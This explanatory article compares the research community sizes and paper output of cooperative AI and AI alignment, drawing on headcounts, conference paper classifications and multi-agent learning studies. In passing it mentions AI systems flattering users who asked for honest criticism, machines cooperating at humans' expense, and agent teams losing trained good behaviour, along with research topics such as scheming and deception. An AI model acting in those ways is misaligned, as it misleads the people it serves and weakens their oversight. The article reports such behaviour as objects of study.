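# Neglectedness of cooperative AI research compared with AI alignment research

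## What the two fields study and what "neglected" means

AI alignment is research on getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and people whose goals at least partly differ achieve good joint outcomes. An alignment researcher might study why a chatbot flatters a user who asked for honest criticism. A cooperative AI researcher might study why an AI agent bargaining for a buyer and another bargaining for a seller fail to reach a deal that the buyer and seller would both have welcomed, even though each agent follows the wishes of the person it works for.

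People choosing a career in AI safety or deciding where to donate often ask which of the two fields is more neglected. Every available count finds far fewer people in cooperative AI than in alignment. The exact ratio depends on how one defines each field, and reasonable definitions differ widely. The ratio also doesn't show where one more researcher would do the most good. A field may be small because nobody has noticed it, because its problems are hard to make progress on, or because companies will eventually solve them without help.

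### What each field studies

The words "do, or try to do" cover two aims. In a 2020 overview of research areas that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, the AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguishes intent alignment, where the system tries to do what someone wants, from impact alignment, where it succeeds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), describes the core problem as building one intelligent system that reliably serves the goals of one human. It compares this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating work to an employee, Bob, and the comparison includes no rival firm with its own Alice and Bob. Alice needs to understand roughly how Bob works, explain what she wants in a way he will understand, and have some way to stop him if he goes wrong, such as cutting off his computer access.

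*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and defined it as AI research that helps people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". The paper sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In pure common interest, whatever helps one party helps the others, as when two people carry a table. In pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Everything in between is a mixed-motive setting, as when two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Only pure conflict rules out cooperation, and it is rare. Of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority leave the players some common interest.

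Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to study four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as norms and rules. In one of their examples, car A is trying to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Even if A serves its owner faithfully, it still needs a way to make that promise credible.

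Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from alignment in their section on the field's scope. Cooperative AI takes agents' fundamental preferences as given, so aligning a machine's preferences with a human's falls "largely outside" it. When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine share the same interests, which makes the pair an edge case among cooperation problems. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because the machine answers to one clear principal (the person or body an agent acts for). They call cooperative AI mainly "horizontal" because it involves several principals, none above the others, whose preferences all count. They also think alignment researchers give too little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

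The name of the field is only slightly older than that paper. The paper's first draft dates from August 2019, and the December 2020 version was prepared for the first Cooperative AI Workshop, held that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. A comment in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground* (2021), presented the case to a wider readership. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, then started with a $15 million commitment, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the foundation dates to 2021.

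The subject is much older. Computer scientists were simulating groups of interacting agents in the 1970s, and Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study mixed-motive problems as well as common-interest ones. Dafoe and colleagues presented the new field as a "bet" that people in scattered areas would gain from talking to one another, and they preferred a name that states a social purpose to neutral ones such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory". The field's size is therefore hard to measure, because a professor with twenty years of work on automated negotiation may belong to it by subject and never use its name.

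In *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* (2024), a staff member of the foundation collected six descriptions of cooperative AI and concluded that the people working in the field had not settled on a definition. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) say in *AI Alignment*, a long survey, that alignment has no universally accepted definition either, partly because the "human" whose intentions matter can be anyone from a single user to all of humanity.

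### How many people, how many AI systems

Critch and Krueger sort the work more neatly. They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine, and label each case by the number of human parties followed by the number of AI systems. The everyday examples below illustrate the four labels.

| Label | Who delegates to what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person or institution, one AI system | A student asks a chatbot to check an essay |
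| Single/multi | One person or institution, several AI systems | A shop owner has one agent order stock and another answer customers |
| Multi/single | Several people or institutions, one AI system | Flatmates who like different temperatures share one smart heating system |
| Multi/multi | Several people or institutions, several AI systems | Travellers' booking agents haggle with airlines' pricing agents |

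Alignment in its plainest sense is the single/single case, and cooperative AI is mainly about the multi/multi case. People disagree about the two middle rows. Applying the labels also takes some judgement. A company counts as a single party if its members cooperate well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, and Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. It is equally unclear whether ten linked programs are ten systems or one large one.

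A technology can also move down the table. Critch and Krueger expect this to happen soon after anyone learns to delegate well to a single powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories to build their own. By 2026 part of this had happened. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint funding call with Google DeepMind and others, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that most multi-agent deployments still involved teams of agents under one principal, but that agents with different principals were beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure. The teams under one principal belong in the single/multi row, which fits neither field neatly.

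### Where the fields overlap

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the hardest area to classify. It means training several AI agents by trial and error in a shared environment, usually to raise performance. Critch thought its most likely use was to help companies run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which he did not count as much help against extinction. He saw more promise in work on cooperation between separately trained agents, though he worried that machines which cooperate well might do so at the expense of humans. Much of the area has had little to do with cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game they studied, then looked at who cited them. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other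 multi-agent research. The keywords were a rough proxy, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap is wide. A count of cooperative AI researchers that includes everyone in multi-agent reinforcement learning will therefore include many people who train machines to win games.

Multi-agent safety, the study of harms that arise when several AI systems interact, overlaps with cooperative AI but also covers collusion and security. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) is hard to classify because it uses multi-agent methods for an alignment aim. It compared individual copies of Anthropic's Claude models with teams of the same models, and found that the good behaviour training had produced in one model did not automatically carry over to the team. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document were effective at closing the gap. The failure is a social one among many agents,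 but their interests don't conflict because they all serve the same principal.

Researchers on human-AI interaction study how people and machines work together. Dafoe and colleagues list this field among those that contribute to cooperative AI, but note that it usually involves one human in charge of one machine, which puts it on the vertical side of their distinction. Critch classifies its robotics branch as single/single.

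Computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions, may partly answer the question of whose values an AI system should follow when it serves many people who disagree. Critch places it under multi/single and thinks alignment, in the narrow sense, leaves it out. Ji and colleagues include it in alignment, along with cooperative AI, which they treat as one of three themes in research on human values. Under their classification, cooperative AI and alignment can't be compared as separate fields, so one can only ask whether cooperative AI gets its fair share of attention within alignment.

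The foundation's staff member divides the fields differently in the 2024 post. They count preventing serious harm among several very powerful AI systems as cooperative AI, but not aligning one system to one set of values. Some cooperative AI research, such as work on AI that helps large groups of people cooperate, is outside AI safety, so a count that starts from a list of AI safety organisations would miss it.

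### A narrow and a wide border for each field

Since no single line will satisfy everyone, it helps to have two for each field.

| Field | Narrow border | Wide border |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Work on getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what one person or institution wants | All technical AI safety: the narrow field plus, for example, robustness, interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside), tests for dangerous abilities and multi-agent safety |
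| Cooperative AI | Work on mixed-motive settings with several principals, with better joint outcomes as its aim | The narrow field plus multi-agent safety, AI tools for human cooperation, research on combining many people's values, and multi-agent reinforcement learning in games that allow cooperation, whatever its purpose |

The wide definition of alignment excludes governance, which the survey by Ji and colleagues includes, so that the comparison is between technical researchers in both fields. The narrow definition of cooperative AI follows the "horizontal" problems of Dafoe and colleagues and a later comment by the 2024 post's author, who would now put more weight on mixed motives.

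Broadly defined, cooperative AI includes engineers who train warehouse robots to keep out of each other's way and never think about trust or conflict. Alignment, broadly defined, includes people who test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. The choice of definitions can therefore greatly affect how neglected cooperative AI appears. Comparing the narrowest definition of cooperative AI with the broadest definition of alignment gives the most lopsided ratio, and doing the reverse gives a milder one. Multi-agent safety falls under both broad definitions, so a careful comparison must avoid counting the same people twice.

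### What "neglected" can mean

The term "neglectedness" comes from a method that many charitable funders use to compare problems. They assess a problem's importance (how much good solving it would do), tractability (how much of it a given proportional increase in effort would solve), and neglectedness (how little effort it receives). Neglectedness matters because ten extra researchers double a field of ten but add only 1% to a field of a thousand. Many problems have nobody working on them because they are trivial or hopeless, so neglectedness alone is not enough to justify working on a problem.

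In practice people use "neglected" in at least three ways.

**Few people now.** This is the meaning that a headcount measures, and the one most people have in mind when they compare two fields.

"Neglected" can mean that few people will work on a problem later. Research takes years to produce results, so the effort a problem will attract by then may matter more than the effort it attracts today. Critch gave each research area neglect scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030, the last of which was a forecast. In 2020 he judged interpretability fairly neglected relative to its value, but he expected that to change because companies would need to understand their own systems to develop products faster.

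A field can be large and still be neglected if it has far too few people for the size of its problem. Critch called human-robot interaction "very neglected compared to where I want to see it", even though it is established and active, because he hoped all of AI research would turn towards it. He raised its scores slightly for that reason, and warned that readers looking for a small field to shape from the start should discount those scores.

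A field can be neglected in one of these senses but not in another. Cooperative AI might have very few researchers today but plenty in five years, if companies whose agents trade with one another start paying for the work. Alignment might have many times more researchers and still have far too few, given what could go wrong. Both fields might be too small for their problems, and comparing their sizes would not show this.

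When the Cooperative AI Foundation chooses what to fund, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It reasons that when several groups are racing to solve the same problem, they will solve it with or without a grant. This test is closest to the forecast sense of neglect, but it applies to a piece of work rather than a whole field. In its 2026 announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the foundation similarly expected market forces to deal with some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Such gaps can exist even in a crowded field, and companies may soon solve some problems in a nearly empty field for their own reasons.

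## How many people work in each field

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of cooperative AI researchers, so comparing the two fields means looking for them within counts of AI safety as a whole. In two such counts from late 2025, people who study several AI systems together make up about one in fifty of those in technical AI safety. Under the narrow and wide definitions in the previous section, alignment has somewhere between 5 and 30 times as many people as cooperative AI. Using a single count for both fields gives a ratio of 40 or more.

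### The size of technical AI safety

Most of these counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, or two people each working half time.

The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates how many FTEs each had in September 2025. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on the analysis, he explained that he had found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself.

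The guesses add up to 629 FTEs, of which 604 were at organisations still operating in 2025. McAleese rounds this to 600. He estimates that another 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, and thought the number of technical researchers could reach 1,000 by the end of the decade. The growth curve he fitted in 2025 rises by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would have had about 730 technical FTEs in September 2026 and would pass 1,000 in 2028.

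The growth figures are less reliable than the 2025 total. Part of the doubling since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations. The curve, however, overstates the early years and understates growth since then, because it assumes every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. For example, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety FTEs from 2010, the year the company started. One commenter remembered at most 30 people working on extreme risks from AI in 2015. The curve shows about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

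An older estimate shows how much the count depends on who is included. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, used three methods to estimate the number in roughly the same year. A database of AI safety organisations gave an average estimate of 196 technical FTEs, and McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes, gave 267. The third method, which also tried to count the relevant share of academic computer science, gave 580, about three times the lowest estimate. Hilton combined the three and estimated about 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

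Estimates have spread further apart since then. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours cites McAleese's total of 1,100 in *Loss of control*, its current profile of the problem, but suspects an undercount because he included only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, including policy work, but gives no breakdown. If a little over half of these people are technical, as in McAleese's count, the technical field has more than a thousand. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggested a far smaller number. She wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred.

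### Cooperative AI in McAleese's table

McAleese gave each organisation one label. Only two have the label "multi-agent alignment": Vincent Conitzer's university research group, with 8 FTEs, and Softmax, a start-up led by Emmett Shear, with 3. That makes 11 of the 629 FTEs in the table, or 1.7%. (The table's footer still says 645, a total from before McAleese removed a duplicate row. The share is 1.7% either way.)

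Eleven is almost certainly too low. The Cooperative AI Foundation is missing from both the technical and non-technical tables. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works partly on preventing conflict between AI systems, is in the non-technical table with 5 FTEs, although some of its research is mathematical. He also gives each organisation only one label, so people who study cooperation inside a larger group aren't shown separately. If three people at Google DeepMind spent all their time on bargaining between agents, he would count them under the company's label, "misc technical AI safety research".

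### Six multi-agent agendas

Sorting the field by research topic avoids this last problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, divides the field into about 70 research agendas and estimates the FTEs for most of them. It lists six agendas under the heading "multi-agent first". The descriptions below follow the review's web page for that group.

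| Agenda | What the work involves | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to the role of collaborator or adviser within good human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving an AI system's working values from idealised civic deliberation | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Using or extending game theory to predict how AI agents behave individually and as a group | 10 |
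| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Designing, testing and auditing settings that contain several AI agents | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Finding technical ways to respect the differing values of human communities | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Treating institutions, economies and cultures, as well as single agents, as things to align | 5–10 |
| All six | | 40–65 |

Only the theory and tools agendas come close to the narrow definition of cooperative AI, which requires several principals with mixed motives. These two agendas have 20 to 25 FTEs in total. The other four agendas are mostly about whose values an AI system should follow or how it should fit into society, so they fit the wide definition.

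Even 20 to 25 may count some people twice. Arb Research names nine people as examples under the tools agenda, and seven of them also appear under theory, among them Conitzer, Lewis Hammond and Caspar Oesterheld. All ten people and groups named under "Aligning what?" also appear under theory. This overlap wouldn't inflate the total if the figures were true FTEs, since a researcher who splits the week between two agendas would add half to each. But Arb Research doesn't explain how it arrived at its staffing figures. If largely the same people work on the theory and tools agendas, the narrow field could be as small as 10 to 15.

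Arb Research acknowledges that its review is rough. The team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Many of the ranges are very wide, such as 10 to 100 FTEs for monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. The ranges are more useful for comparing agendas than for counting the people working on each.

All the other agendas with estimates add up to about 1,600 FTEs at the low end and 3,300 at the high end, counting "100+" as 100 and ">500" as 500. The six multi-agent agendas therefore make up about 2% of the total, close to the 1.7% in McAleese's table. The full sums surely include a lot of double counting, since many people work on several agendas, but this affects both sides of the comparison.

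Nearly a third of the lower total comes from Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on "iterative alignment". These are mainly the post-training teams at AI companies, who adjust a model after its first round of training so that it follows instructions and behaves well. The qualifier "in some sense" is justified because making a chatbot follow instructions is ordinary product development as well as alignment by the definition used here. A company would pay for most of this work even if nobody there worried about AI risk.

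The gap between McAleese's 11 people and Arb Research's 40 to 65 comes largely from how they classify the same organizations. Arb Research lists ACS Research, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI Objectives Institute under its multi-agent agendas. McAleese counts all three elsewhere: ACS as "interdisciplinary" (5 FTEs), the Meaning Alignment Institute as "value learning" (3), and the AI Objectives Institute in the non-technical table (16). Moving these three and the Center on Long-Term Risk into the multi-agent group would raise his 11 to 40. That is probably too high, because some of their staff work on other things.

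The only direct figures on the cooperative AI community are attendance numbers for the foundation's summer school. The foundation reported more than 65 students and early-career professionals in *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) and 45 early-career participants in *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). These figures are a poor measure of the field's size, because some participants will go into other work and established researchers don't attend as students. But they do suggest that at least as many people are interested in entering the field as Arb Research found working in it.

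### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The size of the alignment field is just as debatable. *PSA*, a short 2026 post by two people who work on AI safety, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It lists only the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered people at universities or working alone. According to the post, most of the rest of the safety community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy or finding ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could cause.

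Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that "probably a few hundred people" were doing what he would call direct alignment work. He agreed that this was fewer than many people think, but said it was "still far from 'almost nobody'". His count includes people who align existing models and people who study why those models go wrong. He thought that excluding incremental work merely because it might not scale to every future system would stretch the meaning of "alignment". His reply is somewhat more credible because he had something to gain from the stricter definition. The post listed his centre first, and he considers its research among the most promising for the hardest version of the problem.

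The two sides disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. One commenter, trying to reconstruct the case for the strict definition, argued that aligning a superintelligent system may be so different that success with current models is little evidence about it, and that researchers who want results now will tend to choose methods that work only because the model is weak. Christiano expects techniques for supervising models on hard-to-check tasks, and a better understanding of how trained behaviour generalises, to remain important as systems improve. He accepted that such methods might fail during very rapid AI progress, and he thinks people underrate foundational work.

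Other commenters found the line hard to apply. One couldn't see why the post included the Alignment Research Center, whose theory is in effect an ambitious form of interpretability, but left out people extending existing interpretability methods. Another objected to including debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge, because it has its own limits. The authors later changed the title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and said they had no strong view on exactly where to draw the line.

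McAleese's labels give a rough check on "a few hundred". The organisations he labels as working on language model safety, reinforcement learning safety, agent theory or similar topics have 128 FTEs in total. The miscellaneous group, which includes Google DeepMind, has another 190, an unknown share of whom do alignment work in the narrow sense, so the range is about 130 to 320. This excludes Anthropic's 40 FTEs, all of whom McAleese puts under interpretability, although the company also has alignment teams. Christiano's figure includes some interpretability research and fits the upper part of this range.

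The strict definition of alignment changes the comparison, because it makes the field about the same size as cooperative AI. Arb Research's agendas on the theory of alignment, which come closest to what the post had in mind, total 14 to 73 FTEs, excluding one agenda with no estimate, while the multi-agent group totals 40 to 65. Someone who accepts the strict definition could conclude that alignment is as neglected as cooperative AI.

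That conclusion would hold cooperative AI to a looser standard than alignment, because much of the work in the multi-agent agendas also uses present-day models. Arb Research lists papers that have current language models play strategic games or test whether communication helps them cooperate. Doubts about whether aligning today's chatbots teaches much about superintelligence apply equally to studying how those chatbots bargain. An equally strict definition would also shrink the count for cooperative AI, perhaps to a handful of theorists, and the ratio would probably rise again.

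### The ratio under each definition

Each cell in the table below gives the number of people in alignment for every person in cooperative AI. The narrow alignment figure is about 300 people, following Christiano. The wide alignment figure is McAleese's 604 active FTEs minus the 11 he labels as multi-agent, so that they aren't counted in both fields. The cooperative AI figures are from Arb Research.

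| | Cooperative AI, narrow: 20–25 | Cooperative AI, wide: 40–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, narrow: about 300 | 300 ÷ 25 = 12, up to 300 ÷ 20 = 15 | 300 ÷ 65 = 4.6, up to 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 |
| Alignment, wide: 593 | 593 ÷ 25 = 24, up to 593 ÷ 20 = 30 | 593 ÷ 65 = 9, up to 593 ÷ 40 = 15 |

The highest ratio is more than six times the lowest, mostly because the definitions of the fields differ. The fairest comparisons define both fields narrowly or both broadly, and these give similar ratios, 12 to 15 with narrow definitions and 9 to 15 with broad ones.

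These ratios are probably too low, because they divide McAleese's figures by Arb Research's, and Arb Research's method produces much larger totals (at least 1,600 people in technical safety, against McAleese's 604). Using one source throughout gives higher ratios. McAleese's table gives 54 to 1 (593 to 11), and Arb Research's gives between 40 to 1 (1,600 to 40) and 51 to 1 (3,300 to 65). McAleese's ratio is too high, given the organisations he labels differently. Arb Research's is better, although it depends heavily on the 500 people in company post-training teams. Without them, it falls to between 28 to 1 and 43 to 1.

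No row includes the large group of multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers who fall under the wide definition of cooperative AI. Neither McAleese nor Arb Research tried to count them, since most don't see their work as AI safety. A full count of the wide field could be several times larger than 65, which would sharply lower the ratio. Whether to include these researchers depends on the purpose of the comparison. A funder worried about conflict between powerful AI systems would leave most of them out.

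### What the counts miss

McAleese's figures for the large companies look too small. He gives 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Arb Research lists 29 people at Google DeepMind, but only as "some names". It lists 17 at OpenAI, two more than McAleese's figure, though some of them also have other duties. At Anthropic it lists 13 safety teams, which would average about three people each if the total were 40. A commenter on McAleese's post thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were and asked whom he had included. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, partly from their published research, and that his figures might be too low because the companies had been growing quickly.

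He also pointed out that many company staff may work on safety only part of the time. The same may be true of university researchers. A researcher who spends half the year testing language models on standard benchmarks and the other half on new alignment methods should count as half an FTE, but McAleese counted such researchers as zero.

Another commenter estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. His 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 figures implied more than 100 for that same year. The commenter reasoned that if earlier editions left out people who were already in the field, the latest one probably does too, and the true number might be 50 to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese answered that some of the revision came from his decision to give every organisation its current size in all earlier years,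 which raises the 2016 figure even if nobody was overlooked. This weakens the inference, but the rest of the revision came from adding organisations, so some undercount is still likely.

Academics are the largest gap. A researcher who works on technical safety at a university told McAleese that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and that plenty of academics work almost entirely on safety without calling it that. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number working on AI safety. The researcher also suggested looking through Chinese research institutes. McAleese's technical table has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. A search mainly in English for the phrase "AI safety" will find few others, even though Arb Research describes academic AI safety work in China as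 growing.

A few other errors make the count too high. The technical table includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a training programme, and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, but some of these people support researchers instead of doing research. The non-technical count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there wrote that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks McAleese had in mind.

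These errors affect the alignment count more, because company staff are much more likely to work on alignment than on cooperation between agents with different principals. A better count of the companies would therefore widen the gap. If McAleese missed half of the people in technical safety and Arb Research found everyone in narrow cooperative AI, the ratio of wide alignment to narrow cooperative AI would double, to between 47 and 59.

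Better counts of university researchers would probably narrow the gap, because many people with the right skills for cooperative AI are in economics or computer science departments that no list of AI safety organisations includes. Adding 50 uncounted academics to narrow cooperative AI would triple the field and lower the ratio from between 24 and 30 to about 8, while adding 50 to wide alignment would only raise its total from 593 to 643.

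## How many papers each field produces

Paper counts include many academics who don't appear on any list of safety organisations. In 2026, a team sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety, of which 45 (1.9%) were mainly about multi-agent safety. This is close to the share of people in the two headcounts. But the literature on multi-agent reinforcement learning is far larger, and counting even a small part of it as cooperative AI would change the comparison a great deal.

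### Sorting 55,794 papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. The team revised its instructions to the model several times and published the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone can check a doubtful case. The team still describes the border between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy. The 2026 data leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

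The size of the gap between the two fields' output depends on which topics count as alignment. Alignment training (training models to behave as people want) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) clearly do.

| What counts as alignment | Papers, 2019–2026 | For each multi-agent safety paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and scalable oversight | 457 + 164 = 621 | 14 |
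| The same, plus interpretability | 621 + 657 = 1,278 | 28 |
| Every safety paper outside multi-agent safety | 2,283 | 51 |

Three smaller topics also fit a narrow definition of alignment: scheming and deception, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave). They have only 66 papers in total, so adding them would raise the ratio from 14 to 15. Whether to count interpretability matters much more, because it is the largest topic and some of it has little to do with getting a system to do what anyone wants.

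The ratio of 14 to 1 falls within the range of 12 to 15 from the headcounts for the narrow definitions. This agreement is partly luck, because "multi-agent safety" is a wider category than narrow cooperative AI, and the model may have put some papers on bargaining or trust in other categories.

The agreement on a share of about 2% is more informative, because the two methods mostly count different people. The team searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could retrieve. Even if it missed a tenth of the links, as it estimates, more than four in five of that year's safety papers came from people with no visible tie to the organisations that headcounts rely on. Multi-agent work is apparently about as rare among these people as among the staff of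 safety organisations.

The team's table of topics doesn't separate papers by year, but it still puts an upper limit on the recent multi-agent share. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. If all 45 multi-agent papers had appeared in those two years, they would make up 2.6% of the two-year total. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 45 are likely to be older. So multi-agent safety may have grown as fast as the rest of AI safety, or slightly faster, but it hasn't caught up. With so few papers, half a dozen more or fewer in one year could create or erase a trend.

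### Ten thousand papers on multi-agent learning

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author published a guide to research areas that might reduce extreme risks from AI. They gave cooperative AI their highest rating for neglectedness, saying that few researchers worked on it. A commenter asked how that fit with the growing literature on multi-agent reinforcement learning, citing a paper that reported nearly 10,000 Google Scholar items on the topic for 2020.

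The figure needs some caution because it counts Google Scholar search results, which include theses, preprints and reports as well as published papers, and also work that mentions the search phrase only in passing. The number of papers about training several agents together must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But the figure is from 2020, and interest has grown since. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) had already called 2019 "a booming year" for the subject. A similar search today would very likely return more results.

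Stricter counts are much smaller. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) collected papers on deep cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn to work as a team, and included only those from leading conferences. It found 29 from April to December 2022. It followed the standards of an earlier collection, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which covered papers from 2016 onward. That collection aimed to include every widely used method but did not claim to be complete.

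Twenty-nine papers in under nine months is still a lot by AI safety standards. In all of 2022, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 48 safety papers in total. If papers on training AI teams count as cooperative AI, the field produced papers about as fast as all of AI safety did in 2022, and calling it neglected would be hard to defend.

### What "cooperative" means in multi-agent learning

Most of these papers shouldn't count, because "cooperative" has a narrower meaning in multi-agent learning than in cooperative AI. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual terms. Each agent *i* has a reward function, *r*ᵢ, which gives it a score for what happens. In a team game all the agents have the same one:

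*r*₁ = *r*₂ = … = *r*ₙ

A team game is therefore a case of pure common interest.

When researchers in this area write about cooperative agents, they usually mean agents on the same team, such as a squad of units in the video game StarCraft or players of Hanabi, a card game in which everyone wins or loses together. These games are hard because each agent may see only part of the situation, its teammates keep changing their behaviour as they learn, and it is difficult to work out which member deserves the credit when the team scores. But no agent can gain by cheating another, so the agents have no reason to bargain, make threats or doubt a promise. Better solutions to these problems help a company that owns all the robots in its warehouse, but do little for two companies whose robots compete for the same loading bay.

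The Center on Long-Term Risk observes in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* that much multi-agent learning research has historically focused on games of pure competition or pure cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues expected much multi-agent research to keep focusing on settings where agents share common interests, and wanted other work to complement it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) comes close to testing whether agents trained as good teammates also behave well when interests conflict. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built 21 small game worlds and about 85 test situations in which trained agents meet others they have never played with. They trained agents with three learning methods. In one version each agent collected its own reward, and in a "prosocial" version the agents shared their rewards, which in effect turned a game of mixed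 interests into a team game.

In two of the games, prosocial agents trained with two of the three methods did about as well as selfish ones when they played among themselves. One of these games was based on the stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. When the prosocial agents played with strangers, their scores fell towards those of an agent moving at random. They had only seen cooperation, so they had learned no defence against players who took advantage of them.

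Sharing rewards did help in Clean Up, a game in which players pick berries for themselves, but the berries stop growing unless someone spends time cleaning the river. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent must balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation. Team games can't fully teach this mixed-motive skill because they give an agent no chance to learn when to be selfish.

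Baumann's master's thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is an example of multi-agent learning research that clearly belongs to cooperative AI. Baumann placed learning agents in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On their own, the agents learned to defect. Baumann then added an outside planner, whose role is roughly that of a regulator or a well-designed market. It observed the agents' moves and gave them extra rewards and penalties based on predictions of how each would adjust its behaviour next. With the planner, the agents learned to cooperate without being given a common goal. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, while in others they still needed it, though less over time.

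Many topics in multi-agent learning can help agents either compete or cooperate. Wong and colleagues list opponent modelling, communication and reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide learning) among the field's five main research areas. A method for predicting another player's moves can help an agent win at poker or help a buyer's agent find a price the seller will accept. Hendrycks and his co-author warned that some work in this area might only make agents better at playing games, and they preferred research that gives AI systems a lasting disposition to cooperate. To sort the papers properly, a reviewer would need to check what each method was for and whether anyone had tried it where interests differ.

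Even a small fraction of this literature could therefore matter a great deal. If one in a hundred of the items from 2020 dealt seriously with mixed motives, that would be about 100 items in one year, more than twice the 45 multi-agent safety papers that the three conferences accepted in eight years. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an illustration, and a search result isn't equivalent to a conference paper, but 45 papers is very unlikely to be the full output of cooperative AI.

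### Papers that the counts miss

The conference data cover only papers in the main programme, leaving out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the team describes as a large part of safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, estimates the number of safety papers on the preprint server arXiv by searching for a set of keywords and counting each paper once. Its estimate for 2025 is 3,813, about five times the 744 that the three conferences accepted that year. Some of the gap exists because the arXiv search uses looser criteria, but much safety research never reaches these conferences.

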